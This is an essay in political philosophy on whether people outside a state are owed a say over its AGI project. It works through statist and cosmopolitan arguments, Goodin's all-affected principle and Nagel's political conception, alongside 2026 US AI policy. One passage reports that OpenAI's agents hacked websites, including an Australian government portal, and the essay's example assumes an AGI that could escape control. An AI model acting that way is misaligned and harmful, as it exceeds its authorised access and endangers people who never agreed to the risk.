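# Do Foreigners Have a Claim to a Say over a Nation's AGI Project? The Statist Objections

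## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. A national AGI project is an effort to build it that one state runs, or directs and protects, for its own strategic purposes. The officials in charge would decide how fast to train the system, how much to test it before anyone uses it, and what to do when a test goes badly. If they decide badly, people in other countries may suffer along with the state's own citizens. Whether those foreigners have a claim to a part in the decisions is a question in political philosophy, and philosophers argued about closely related questions long before anyone built a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its day).

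The least disputed point is that outsiders bear part of the risk. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus, so the warning is better evidence that the risk extends to people outside the United States than of how large it is. Smaller harms have already crossed borders, reaching Australia, whose citizens do not elect the US officials who could regulate OpenAI. The company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites that included an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

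Statism is the view that full duties of justice, and the accountability that goes with them, hold only among people who share a state. *International Distributive Justice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the example of a Canadian whose working life depends on the American economy. He still gets no vote in American elections, and Canadian law governs his dealings. Few people object to this arrangement, so statists ask why AGI should be different.

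Statists do not hold that foreigners count for nothing. They accept a duty of humane treatment, which every state owes to every person whatever their citizenship: respect for basic rights, and relief of extreme need. Even Thomas Nagel, who denies that any claims of justice reach past the state, accepts that we must keep people from starving and from assault and murder. So the statist answer to the foreigner is that she can demand humane treatment and cannot demand a part in the decision. (How far humane treatment already restricts a project that might kill her is a harder matter than the slogan suggests.)

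The cosmopolitan claim is a claim by people outside a state to share in its decisions as human beings, not as citizens. It draws on cosmopolitanism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) defines as the view that every human being is an ultimate unit of moral concern and has a right to equal consideration of her interests, whatever her nationality.

That definition does not by itself give foreigners a say. A project director could weigh a Bolivian's life exactly as heavily as an Ohioan's, choose the safest course for both, and never tell the Bolivian anything. He would have considered her interests equally without giving her any part in the decision. A cosmopolitan who wants her to have one needs a further premise, usually the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Calling the risk a problem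 of global justice doesn't help much either. In the same encyclopedia entry, a problem qualifies if, for instance, actions traceable to one state harm the residents of another. An AGI disaster would easily meet that condition, but meeting it doesn't settle what the foreigners may demand.

### The forms a say can take

A say is a part in a decision to which someone has a right. It comes in at least five forms. From weakest to strongest, they are:

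1. Information. Officials tell outsiders what they are building and what could go wrong. A domestic request of this kind is ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which a coalition asked the US government to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The signatories wanted to read the framework. They did not ask to approve it.
2. Consultation. Officials ask outsiders for their views before deciding, and may then ignore what they hear.
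3. A duty to answer objections. Outsiders object, and officials must reply with reasons that meet the objection. The officials can still go ahead, but they have to explain themselves first.
4. A vote. Outsiders' choices count towards the result under a fixed rule, and officials must accept the result.
5. A veto. The holder can stop the project alone. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions a proposal of this kind: "golden shares" in AI companies, which would let governments block decisions that threaten public safety.

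Most of the confusion about foreigners and AGI comes from arguing about "a say" without specifying which form is meant. One person holds that Kenyans deserve a say, meaning that somebody should warn them and listen to their objections. Another replies that foreigners have no business voting on American policy, which may be correct but doesn't address the first person's view. Someone else plausibly shows that a state must warn people before it exposes them to danger, then mistakenly infers that the project may not proceed without the world's consent. Warning is the first form of say and consent is the fifth, and an argument for a duty to warn gives very little support to a consent requirement.

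The forms also require the citizens of the building state to give up different things. Sharing information means giving up secrecy, which may matter a great deal if they have rivals. Consultation and answers take time. Only a vote or a veto takes away some of their control over the decision, which is the loss that worries statists most. So a statist and a cosmopolitan could agree about the first three forms and disagree only about the last two.

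The scale ranks the forms by formal control over the result, which is different from actual influence. One vote among eight billion gives the person who casts it almost no influence, whereas an engineer who has found a real flaw, and whom officials must answer, might change the outcome. So a vote ranks higher on the scale but could be less useful than a right to an answer.

The scale also doesn't specify who holds the say. In Kim's example, governments would hold the golden shares. A farmer whose government holds a veto depends on that government to use it for her, and the government may prefer to trade the veto for something else.

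A say is also different from leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, with the members of the European Union, should let AI companies into their markets only if the companies pass agreed safety tests. That might work very well, but it would work because those countries have large markets, whether or not they had a right to be heard. A poor country with a small market may have the same claim but nothing to bargain with. According to the same summary, more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Depending on its rules, an agency could turn leverage into a standing right for its members.

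### Rawls and the border

The modern debate about what justice requires across borders began with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although the book contains little on the subject. In it, the American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for the basic structure of their society, meaning its major institutions and how they divide the benefits of cooperation. He imagined them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they would occupy. Rawls argued that they would accept the difference principle, under which inequalities in income and other basic goods are just only if they benefit the worst-off.

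He applied this demanding principle inside a single society but asked for much less between states. States should treat one another fairly, under rules close to the international law of his day, and he expected "no surprises" in those rules.

Several of Rawls's readers thought his premises applied beyond a single society. Rawls held that the accident of being born into a class or a race cannot justify an inequality. Thomas Pogge replied that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", as unearned as class or race, so a consistent Rawlsian should judge the world's institutions by how they treat the world's worst-off. Charles Beitz added the empirical claim that trade and international institutions already form a global scheme of cooperation. He concluded that the people behind the veil of ignorance should not know their citizenship either, and that the difference principle applies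 to everyone in the world.

Rawls answered in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) by making peoples the parties who choose the principles. For most purposes, a people is a nation with its own state. Under the eight principles they agree on, peoples are independent and equal. They must keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, honour human rights, and wage war only in self-defence and with restrictions on its conduct. They must also assist societies too burdened by poverty or weak institutions to sustain a decent political order. Rawls includes neither the difference principle nor any other rule limiting inequality between peoples as such.

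Unlike the difference principle, the duty of assistance ends once every society can govern itself decently. After that, it sets no limit on how rich the rich may be. Even before then, it need not involve much money, since a society with failing institutions may need advice and expertise more than funds.

Rawls gave two main reasons for stopping there. A people chooses its own policies on saving, education and population, and it would be disrespectful to make another people pay for the results. He also held that there is no global basic structure of the kind that makes inequality objectionable at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on distributive justice points out an awkward consequence of the first reason. Rawls counted some non-democratic societies as well-ordered, so a person could end up poor through policies she had no hand in choosing, and under his theory she would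 have no complaint against richer peoples. Anyone worried about a foreign AGI project is in a similar position, except that the policies are another country's.

This debate bears less on a say than one might hope, because Rawls and his early critics were arguing about shares of wealth. According to the same entry, some cosmopolitans separate the distributive part of his theory from the part about political rights, because there is no world polity in which anyone could hold a democratic right. So if Beitz had won the argument outright, a Bolivian would have a strong claim to benefit from AGI but no obvious claim to help decide whether anyone builds it. The nearest thing to a say in *The Law of Peoples* is the principle that peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them. That right belongs to peoples and covers only agreements, so it doesn't apply when a state builds AGI by itself without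 making one.

Later statists did keep the theory's two-level structure, with full justice at home and a minimum abroad, and looked for the feature of a state that would justify it. Nagel proposes a common sovereign authority acting in its members' name, and others point to legal coercion. If one of these features also explains why citizens have a right to take part in decisions, it might show that foreigners have no such right.

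### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

The leading AGI projects belong to private companies under the jurisdiction of one state, the United States, with China as the main rival power.

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord with President Donald Trump (WSVN, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Each company promises to keep internal controls on its models, have its own team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee read the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force (The Korea Times, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, 2026), although its text leaves room for later laws. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public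 authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises.

The accord's text, published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it is meant to benefit "the American people and the world". It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", but gives the rest of the world no role in checking that companies do this, and Americans no direct role.

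Washington has set up several bodies whose names might suggest a government AGI project. One is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the national intelligence director Jay Clayton ("super intelligence" is the administration's word for AI). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but lists no foreign groups. The Justice Department has its own task force, which coordinates legal enforcement and protects the American lead from foreign misuse, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, is closer to a joint effort because several developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to it, according to Townhall's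 *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), but its work is research with AI. On 30 October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was still urging the government to take the companies over.

By late November 2026, the US government had announced no project of its own to build AGI, though this doesn't rule out a secret one.

Even so, the state is involved. The Department of War has agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow "our companies" to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A national AGI project includes one that a state "directs and protects". The state already provides protection, but it directs the work only in some respects, because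 the companies still choose what to train and mostly when to release it.

Foreign governments have obtained very little, and most of that has gone to China. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which would provide information in the sense above, but only after an incident. The mechanism was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A few days later Trump said that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ noted that nobody had supplied details. The day before, he had told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation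 meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

The nine partners in VOA's report signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It commits them to act together against theft and smuggling. This gives them a role in guarding the technology but not in deciding whether to build it. The Netherlands, Kenya and Bolivia are not among the nine.

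### An invented project and three claimants

Philosophers' tests are easier to judge against a fixed example. The one used here is invented, because no government project is on public view. Suppose the US government itself runs a project to build AGI. It has a working system and must decide whether to build a more powerful one, which might escape its operators' control and do great harm everywhere.

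The statist's case is stronger if the government builds the system, because citizens elect the people in charge and can remove them. This is a very clear example of the accountability that statists want to protect. If a company builds it instead, American citizens have only indirect control, so a foreigner who asks to be treated as they are would not be asking for much.

The country has about 340 million citizens in a world of about 8.2 billion people. The first figure is closer to the number of people who live in the United States, including noncitizens, but the difference does not affect the argument. That leaves about 7.9 billion outsiders, or 23 for every citizen. If everyone in the world had an equal vote on the project, the citizens who pay for it would cast a little over 4 percent of the votes.

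Three of the outsiders ask for a part in the decision.

The first is an engineer in the Netherlands who works on the kind of machines that make the project's chips. Her firm supplies these machines, and the project would stall without them. She has a trade relationship with the project through her employer, and the firm has some leverage over it.

The second is a data worker in Kenya. A contractor pays him to label data, which means sorting and tagging the examples the system learns from. He helps train the system, but he has no contract with the US government and may not know whose system it is.

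The third is a farmer in Bolivia who sells nothing to the project, does no work for it, and has never used anything it made.

If the new system escapes control, it threatens all three equally. They differ in their ties to the people taking the risk, and the farmer's only tie to those people is being exposed to the risk they take.

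## Checking whether being affected is enough

The Bolivian farmer's one ground for her claim is that the project could kill her, and everyone else on earth shares that ground. Under the all-affected principle, it is enough to entitle her to some influence over the decision. In the principle's best-known modern wording, the American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he also saw that it could extend to foreigners. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because American politics had such profound consequences for their country.

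Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, retell Dahl's story and add a case closer to AGI. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather or escape the rising sea, while others get worse storms. Neither Texas nor the federal government stops him, but foreign governments send spies to Texas, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray then imagine that the United States is well governed and that its people back him because they expect to gain from the cooling. American democracy would have worked as intended, but the people under the worse storms would still have had no part in the decision.

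The changed version is the useful one here because the foreigners can no longer complain that American institutions failed, only that those institutions left them out. Unlike the cooling, which is sure to hurt somebody, an AGI project exposes everyone to a chance of disaster and offers many of them a chance of benefit, so it is harder to say whom the project affects.

### Goodin's argument

In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin took the principle further than most of its defenders. He starts from a gap in democratic theory, which holds that the people should decide. A vote can't settle who belongs to the demos, the group entitled to take part. Suppose Americans voted on whether Bolivians may vote on the project. Bolivians could object that this vote had left them out too. A further vote on who may take part in that one would meet the same objection, and so on without end.

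Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, think theorists make too much of this regress. They imagine a monarch who has to resign and, just before handing power to the people, guarantees everyone a fair and equal chance to argue their case before a vote. Nobody voted for that rule, and the people might even have rejected it, but decisions made under it still look democratic. This seems right. It means that Americans can decide about AGI democratically even though no vote ever fixed who counts as an American, but it doesn't show that they are the right people to decide.

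Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, looks for a criterion for who belongs in the electorate rather than accepting whatever electorates history has produced. Without one, a community in which one person in a thousand has the vote would be no less democratic than one in which every adult has it, and the people who campaigned for votes for women, or for African Americans, would have been wrong to do so in the name of democracy. Goodin regards that as absurd.

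He finds it by asking why the usual electorates seem reasonable. Most consist of people who share a territory, and people who live close together constantly affect one another. In a later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin says that dealings between people who live near each other are usually more frequent, wider in range, deeper and more certain. Territory was a rough substitute for these things. It stops working as one when a government can do as much to people 6,000 miles away as to its own citizens, so Goodin thinks we should go back to what territory stood for, people's interests.

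One alternative is to give a say only to the people whom a law binds. An anonymous reader's notes on Goodin's 2007 article, posted in 2021 under the article's title, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, include his example of a fishing quota that binds only a country's own fishermen but also affects foreign ones. The farmer is in the same position as the foreign fishermen, because the project affects her but its director gives her no orders.

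The meaning of "affected" then poses a problem for the argument. The natural reading is that people have a say if the decision actually affects them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains why Goodin rejects this reading. Suppose officials must either approve a project or do nothing. Approval would affect only Ana, and doing nothing would affect only Ben. On the natural reading, only Ana may vote if the officials approve the project, and only Ben may vote if they don't, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the decision has been made.

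Risk makes this worse. Suppose the officials build the more powerful system. If by good luck it never escapes, the decision didn't harm the farmer, so she never had a claim on that ground. If it does escape, she had a claim all along, but she finds out only when she is dying. Because this test depends on the outcome, it is no use to anyone who has to decide beforehand.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. That includes Ana and Ben, and it includes the farmer whether or not the system escapes. Goodin counts every possible outcome of every possible agenda, not just the options officials are considering, because whoever chooses the options has already made much of the decision. If officials offer only "build it quickly" and "build it slowly", they have excluded "don't build it" without asking anyone. The money for the project could also have paid for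 a road, a vaccine or a war, and every person alive has an interest in one of those. Goodin therefore accepts, in a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, that ideally almost every person alive would vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made.

On a middle reading, only people who will probably be affected have a say. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, list this reading among the choices that defenders of the principle have to make, and Goodin's 2011 wording combines it with the expansive one. For AGI, a threshold based only on probability works badly. Suppose the system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and the threshold is 50 percent. Then the risk of being killed gives nobody a say, but a near-certain one-cent fall in the price of potatoes gives a potato farmer one. The seriousness of the harm has to count along with its probability.

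### Goodin's fallback

Goodin knows that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical. In *Democratically Binding* he adds that pursuing one might even be morally undesirable in the world as it is, because people have limited sympathy for strangers. He wants a workable arrangement that comes close. According to the reader's notes, he considers limiting an electorate's power to matters in which its members have direct interests, and he ends with compensation, where a state decides for itself but pays the outsiders it affects, under a body of law agreed by the whole world.

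Ben Saunders proposes something similar in *Defining the demos*. On his view, any group may run its own affairs, just as a person may, but it must not impose harm on outsiders. Democracy then requires the group to give outsiders votes only if it can't avoid harming them.

For most cross-border harms, these proposals look milder than Goodin's vote. A factory can filter its smoke or pay its neighbours for the harm to their lungs. For AGI, a rule against endangering outsiders could be much stricter than a vote. A worldwide majority might approve the project because many people would accept some danger in return for cures and cheap goods, but the rule could still forbid it. Compensation could instead be too weak. It would suit an incident such as the intrusion into an Australian government portal, where the victims are alive and somebody can estimate the damage, but it would not work if the system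 killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or receive payment.

Saunders's exception also matters here, because he leaves room for giving outsiders a vote if the project can't remove the danger to them and somebody is going to run it anyway. The exception would lapse if the danger were small enough, but how small is a question about risk that the duty of humane treatment also raises.

### Nozick's suitors

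The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example in which four men propose to a woman. Her choice will greatly affect each of them, and perhaps also other women who hope to marry one of the four. Yet nobody would suggest that the five of them vote on whom she should marry. The decision is hers, and the rejected men had no right to a say in it.

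This is a very strong objection to the principle in its simple form. Counting only serious effects doesn't answer it, because losing the person you love is about as serious as effects get in ordinary life. Reducing the suitors' share doesn't help either, because giving each of them even a tenth of a vote would be outrageous.

The objection is weaker against the farmer's claim. The project endangers her life, which already belongs to her, whereas the woman only withholds something that the men wanted but had no right to. If the woman proposed to set fire to all four men's houses, they would have grounds to object, and her freedom to choose a husband would be no defence. Lagerspetz similarly says that only harms can create a right to participate, and he would exclude trivial harms and the "harm" that busybodies feel at how their neighbours live.

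If the United States decides not to build AGI, the farmer may miss out on a medicine that AGI would have invented. She is then like a suitor in Nozick's example, and she has no evident right to a say in whether Americans invent things for her. But if the United States builds AGI and puts her life at risk, she is no longer like the suitor. Goodin's expansive reading does not distinguish these cases, because it counts every possible effect on anyone's interests.

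But the repair creates a problem for defenders of the principle. The farmer's claim now rests on her right not to be killed, and a right of that kind usually supports a prohibition. Someone who learns that her neighbours are about to vote on burning down her house would tell them that it isn't a matter for a vote, rather than ask to take part. The farmer could reasonably say the same to the project, and she would be asking for more protection than one vote in eight billion could give her.

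### The size of the demos

Size alone is a weak objection to Goodin's worldwide demos in this case, though many readers take it as proof that he went wrong somewhere. A worldwide vote on a Texas school board is absurd because the board hardly matters to Bolivians, but whether to run a risk of killing everyone is everyone's business, even if a worldwide vote on it would be very hard to organise. Goodin's later chapter also allows a more limited arrangement, in which distant people vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide up their powers. A worldwide electorate could then decide whether to build the more powerful system, and an American one could decide everything else.

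Lagerspetz has a better objection. People wanted the principle because they hoped it would show where one electorate should end and the next begin. On Goodin's reading, the ideal electorate has no boundaries, and when practical limits force us to draw some, the principle doesn't determine where they go. Getting as close as possible to the ideal is no guide unless we know in what respect to be close. If the whole world can't vote, it doesn't follow that a single country should, since whatever made the worldwide vote impractical or wrong may count against the national one as well. This is also a problem for statists, who can't defend an American vote on AGI merely as the nearest workable thing to a world vote. They need a separate reason to think that citizens are the right group.

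Goodin answers the worry about including too many people by arguing that the extra voters do no harm. He assumes that people vote according to their interests, so those with nothing at stake vote at random and their votes cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices and meddle in other people's business. In his example of a thousand people with a stake and a million without, the unaffected majority could easily outvote those with something to lose.

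Goodin's answer fails even on his own assumption that unaffected people vote at random, because it leaves the affected people too little control over their own affairs. Random votes rarely cancel exactly. If a million unaffected people each toss a coin, the gap between the two sides will typically be around a thousand votes. A thousand affected people who all vote the same way will therefore still lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the larger side among them will lose about 42 percent of the time.

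The other common reply is to give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Fung and Gray call this the more natural reading of the principle, though harder to put into practice. They point out that some institutions already come close to it. For example, parents can join the association at their children's school but not at every school in the country. Dahl thought the same tendency helped explain why the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 political entities.

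Proportional influence works well for the project's ordinary decisions. People living next to a data centre would have the most say over its noise, and the farmer would have almost none. But it changes very little for the decision that matters most. Suppose everyone on earth has one unit at stake in not being killed, and each American citizen has one more unit at stake in the project's costs and benefits. Citizens would then hold about 8 percent of the influence, up from about 4 percent. They would reach a majority only if each had more than 23 times as much at stake as each outsider, and it is hard to see how an American could have that much more at stake than a Bolivian whose life is at risk.

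Proportional influence also weakens political equality. Dahl raised this problem when he asked whether people who pay more tax should have more voice. A billionaire has far more money at stake in the project than the farmer, and so would get more influence. Anyone who wants to exclude financial stakes has to say which stakes count, and the obvious candidate is basic rights alone. But then the three claimants and the project's director again have equal claims to influence.

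(Sarah Song and David Miller object to an unlimited demos for another reason, that democracy needs a bounded one to work, which bears on what foreign votes would do to the accountability that citizens already have.)

### Being counted and having power

Someone can take full account of your interests without letting you decide anything. Goodin writes of "all affected *interests*" and recognises that the wording matters. We usually protect people's interests by giving them votes, because they are usually the best judges of those interests. Where people can't act for themselves, we appoint guardians. Future generations are a hard case because they can't vote. A disaster would deprive them of everything, yet even a worldwide election would leave them out. Lagerspetz insists that appointing someone to speak for them isn't a form of participation, since they can't authorise a representative.

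On Goodin's account, the project's director could act as the farmer's guardian only if he knew what was really in her interest and was willing to act on it when it conflicted with his own. He knows that she wants to live, but he doesn't know how much danger she would accept for a better chance of curing her child, and she may be the only person who does. His willingness is even more doubtful. If he thinks a rival country is three months behind, he has a strong reason to persuade himself that another three months of testing would be excessive.

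This gives the farmer an argument that decision-makers should have to consult her, or people like her, and answer what they say, rather than just consider her interests. It doesn't obviously support giving her a vote. Fung and Gray count several things weaker than a vote as influence, including standing to speak in a public council and rules that require decision-makers to review the effects on the people concerned. Such rules would leave the farmer passive, but they could protect her better than a vote if a court enforced them.

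Company leaders' descriptions of an AGI future often leave their beneficiaries passive in this way. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, analyses two essays from 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. The most prominent beneficiaries in these essays are people suffering disease, poverty and authoritarian rule in the developing world. Barkett observes that they appear as "objects of the imaginary's beneficence" and not as its authors (in sociology, an "imaginary" is a shared picture of a desirable future). The essays also present delay as leaving these people to suffer, which puts the burden of justifying delay on the companies' critics.

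Barkett studied two texts by company heads, so the finding isn't evidence about how a government project would treat foreigners. Writing an essay about the future without consulting everyone in it also isn't unjust in itself. But the pattern is worth watching for, because a director who cites the farmer's poverty as a reason to hurry is using the farmer's interests in an argument she has had no chance to answer, and she might well prefer to wait.

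### Macdonald's version for global institutions

In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, Terry Macdonald tries to keep the principle without accepting Goodin's conclusion that everybody should have a vote on everything. She objects that his version is impractical and also redundant, since we could derive the same conclusion directly from the cosmopolitan idea that everyone counts, without asking who is affected.

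Macdonald begins with existing institutions, including companies, charities and international bodies as well as states. She argues that affected people have a claim to be included in an institution that has a substantial capacity to advance their interests. Being affected by an institution is not enough, because people must also share enough interests with the other participants to act together. Her example is a company that pollutes a town and then invites the residents to a consultation. Such consultations are often public relations, because companies lack the expertise to set good environmental standards and sometimes don't want to. The residents may gain more power from a new regulator, or from a process that includes governments and campaign groups, even though it is less directly connected to the pollution.

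Under this version, the farmer's best claim may be to an international inspectorate with access to the test results, rather than to a place inside the project. She and the American public share an interest in not dying, which counts in favour of including her. But if the project's purpose is to stay ahead of a rival, a Bolivian delegate who asks for another year of testing will be heard politely and have no influence. An inspectorate could do more for the farmer. No such body has that access today, so someone would have to create it. Macdonald allows for that, provided that people build gradually on existing arrangements.

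Macdonald's version also distinguishes between the three claimants, which Goodin's doesn't. She counts everyday behaviour as a form of political agency, including where people put their resources and whether they cooperate or stall. The Dutch engineer and her colleagues could slow the supply of machines, and the Kenyan worker and his colleagues could do their labelling badly or stop. The farmer, whose only tie to the project is that it affects her, has nothing to withhold. She has the fewest ways to put pressure on the project, so a principle that starts from existing institutions may serve her worst. Macdonald concedes that her approach can leave unjust inequalities standing and sometimes reinforce them. She defends it as a guide to which institutions deserve support now, not as an account of a just world.

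### Legitimacy and consent in writing about AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal use democratic theory to argue against judging AI governance only by its results, because how people make the decisions also matters. In their view, much of the existing global governance of AI lacks features that political legitimacy requires. A safe AGI built by a few officials who answered to no one would not satisfy them. But they assume from the start that AI governance is global in scope and that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy. A statist would dispute the combination of these assumptions. He could accept that any international AI agency must be democratic, but deny that an American project must be democratic towards anyone except Americans.

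Other writers go much further and claim that nobody may build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, without humanity's consent. Rost (2026) attributes this view to "prominent researchers" in one sentence of the introduction to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper mainly about whether an AI system could legitimately govern people. Rost cites a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and an essay by Anthony Aguirre. Rost lists the essay with the subtitle "ASI without humanity's consent is theft", but that is not its subtitle. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) promises to explain why and how we should "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and what to build instead.

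The case in both titles is against building the technology because of what it would do, and that case doesn't depend on consent. If building it would kill everyone, it would be a bad idea even if every country voted for it. A consent requirement is a separate claim about who may authorise a danger, and it needs its own argument.

Requiring consent is also far more demanding than anything Goodin proposes. He would give the farmer a vote, but she could be outvoted. If every person must agree, she has a veto, and so does everybody else, including people who would rather risk building AGI than risk dying from a disease it might cure. If only most people or most governments must agree, many individuals will face the danger without having consented. Rost also mentions a public statement from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for international action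 against uncontrolled development of superintelligence and has over 133,000 signatures. That is roughly one in 62,000 people worldwide, so the signatures show that many people are worried, but they are weak evidence of what humanity would accept.

### The test applied to the engineer, the data worker and the farmer

All three claimants pass the test of being affected, because the system could kill any of them if it escaped. The test therefore gives the engineer and the data worker the same claim as the farmer.

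That result is attractive because the farmer's life counts even if she has no contract, no employer and no government with a large market. If a claim depended on ties to the project, the people likely to gain least from it would also have the weakest grounds for objecting when it endangered them.

The same result shows how blunt the test is. The engineer's firm supplies machines that the project can't do without, and the data worker spent his days helping to train the system. Many people would think that the data worker, at least, has a further complaint if the project treats him as a stranger. If he does, it comes from some other principle, because under this one his work adds nothing to his claim. The test also doesn't determine whether the three should have notice, consultation, an answer, a vote or a veto, which give very different amounts of influence over a decision.

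Even if AGI will affect everyone, it doesn't follow that everyone should have a vote on it, though people often argue as if it did. The argument needs another premise. Nozick's example of the suitors refutes the most obvious one, that people may vote on whatever affects them. It doesn't refute the narrower premise that people should have some influence over decisions that endanger their basic rights. To get from influence to a vote, one would also have to show that nothing weaker than a vote would protect these people, or that power over other people's lives is wrong unless they share in it as equals.

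Fung and Gray describe a modest use for the principle that needs neither of these additions. It can work as a tripwire, so that when a decision threatens people's important interests and they have no way to influence it, something may be wrong and we should find out what. All three claimants meet this condition. A statist could agree, and then argue that the problem is the danger, which the project should reduce, and that the foreigners' lack of a vote is no more unjust than the Canadian's in American elections.

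## Checking for a shared authority: Nagel's political conception

A statist can grant that the project endangers the farmer and still deny her an equal say in the decision, because she doesn't live under the authority that makes it. The best-known argument for this reply is Thomas Nagel's, published in English in 2005 as *The Problem of Global Justice* and later in an authorised Spanish translation as *El problema de la justicia global* (Nagel, 2015).

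Nagel compares two views of where duties of justice come from. On the cosmopolitan view, we owe fair terms to everyone in the world, and states are tools for providing those terms. On the view he calls the political conception, the state itself creates the duty. People owe socioeconomic justice, meaning a fair distribution of opportunities, income and other social goods, only to those who share their state. He compares this to marrying or having children, which nobody has to do but which brings new obligations. Likewise, Americans would owe Bolivians equality if the two shared a state, but Americans have no duty to form one with them.

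Nagel finds it hard to choose between the two views, and he admits that the political conception is very convenient for people in rich countries. He still thinks it is probably correct, since a convenient view can be true.

### The argument as numbered premises

Nagel starts from the puzzle behind Pogge's reply to Rawls. If nationality is as much an accident of birth as class or race, why should it decide where the other accidents matter? It can't be because a society affects its members' lives so deeply, since its immigration law may affect foreigners just as deeply. Nagel looks instead at what a state asks of its members. His argument runs roughly as follows:

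1. A state imposes its rules by force on people who mostly did not choose to join it and can't easily leave.
2. It imposes them in its members' name, and expects members to accept its authority even when they disagree with a decision.
3. Each member therefore has a double role, as a subject of the rules and as one of their supposed authors.
4. Because of that role, members share responsibility for what the rules produce, and they have standing to ask why they should accept arbitrary inequalities among themselves.
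5. Only people in the double role have that standing.
6. A state enforces some of its rules against outsiders, but it doesn't make those rules in their name or ask them to uphold the rules.
7. So a state need not show outsiders that it gave their interests equal consideration. It does enough if its policy respects their prepolitical rights, which people hold before and apart from any state. The right not to be killed is one of these.

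Because of the word "supposed" in the third premise, members need not have written the laws or voted for them. In a footnote, Nagel extends the argument to colonies and to military occupations, such as those of Germany and Japan after the Second World War. An occupier who sets up a legal system expects the population to support it and claims that it serves their interests. Nagel thinks this is enough for the occupier to owe them justice. So someone can have the double role without having any say.

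The fourth premise is open to doubt. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a lecturer's notes on a class about the article, records that one student could not see what responsibility for the rules has to do with accidents of birth. The lecturer agreed. He also suspected that the argument conflates two claims, that people who comply with the rules must reduce the inequalities and that people who have to comply have special grounds to complain about them. Other students asked whether equality would matter less in a monarchy, where people are less responsible for the laws, which would be a perverse result. The footnote on colonies suggests that Nagel would avoid this result, but only by counting almost any government as ruling in its subjects' name.

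### From the border to the project

Nagel's main example is immigration. Suppose American officials turn back a woman who wants to work in Texas. The decision may determine what kind of life her children have, and the officials will use force if she tries to enter anyway. But they don't claim to act in her name, and nobody expects her to support the law, so on Nagel's view they don't have to explain why her interests counted for less than a Texan's. According to his English text, as quoted in Pomona College's notes, it is enough that such policies toward outsiders "do not violate their prepolitical human rights". He accepts that in extreme circumstances refusing to admit someone can violate human rights or the duty to rescue, and he mentions political asylum.

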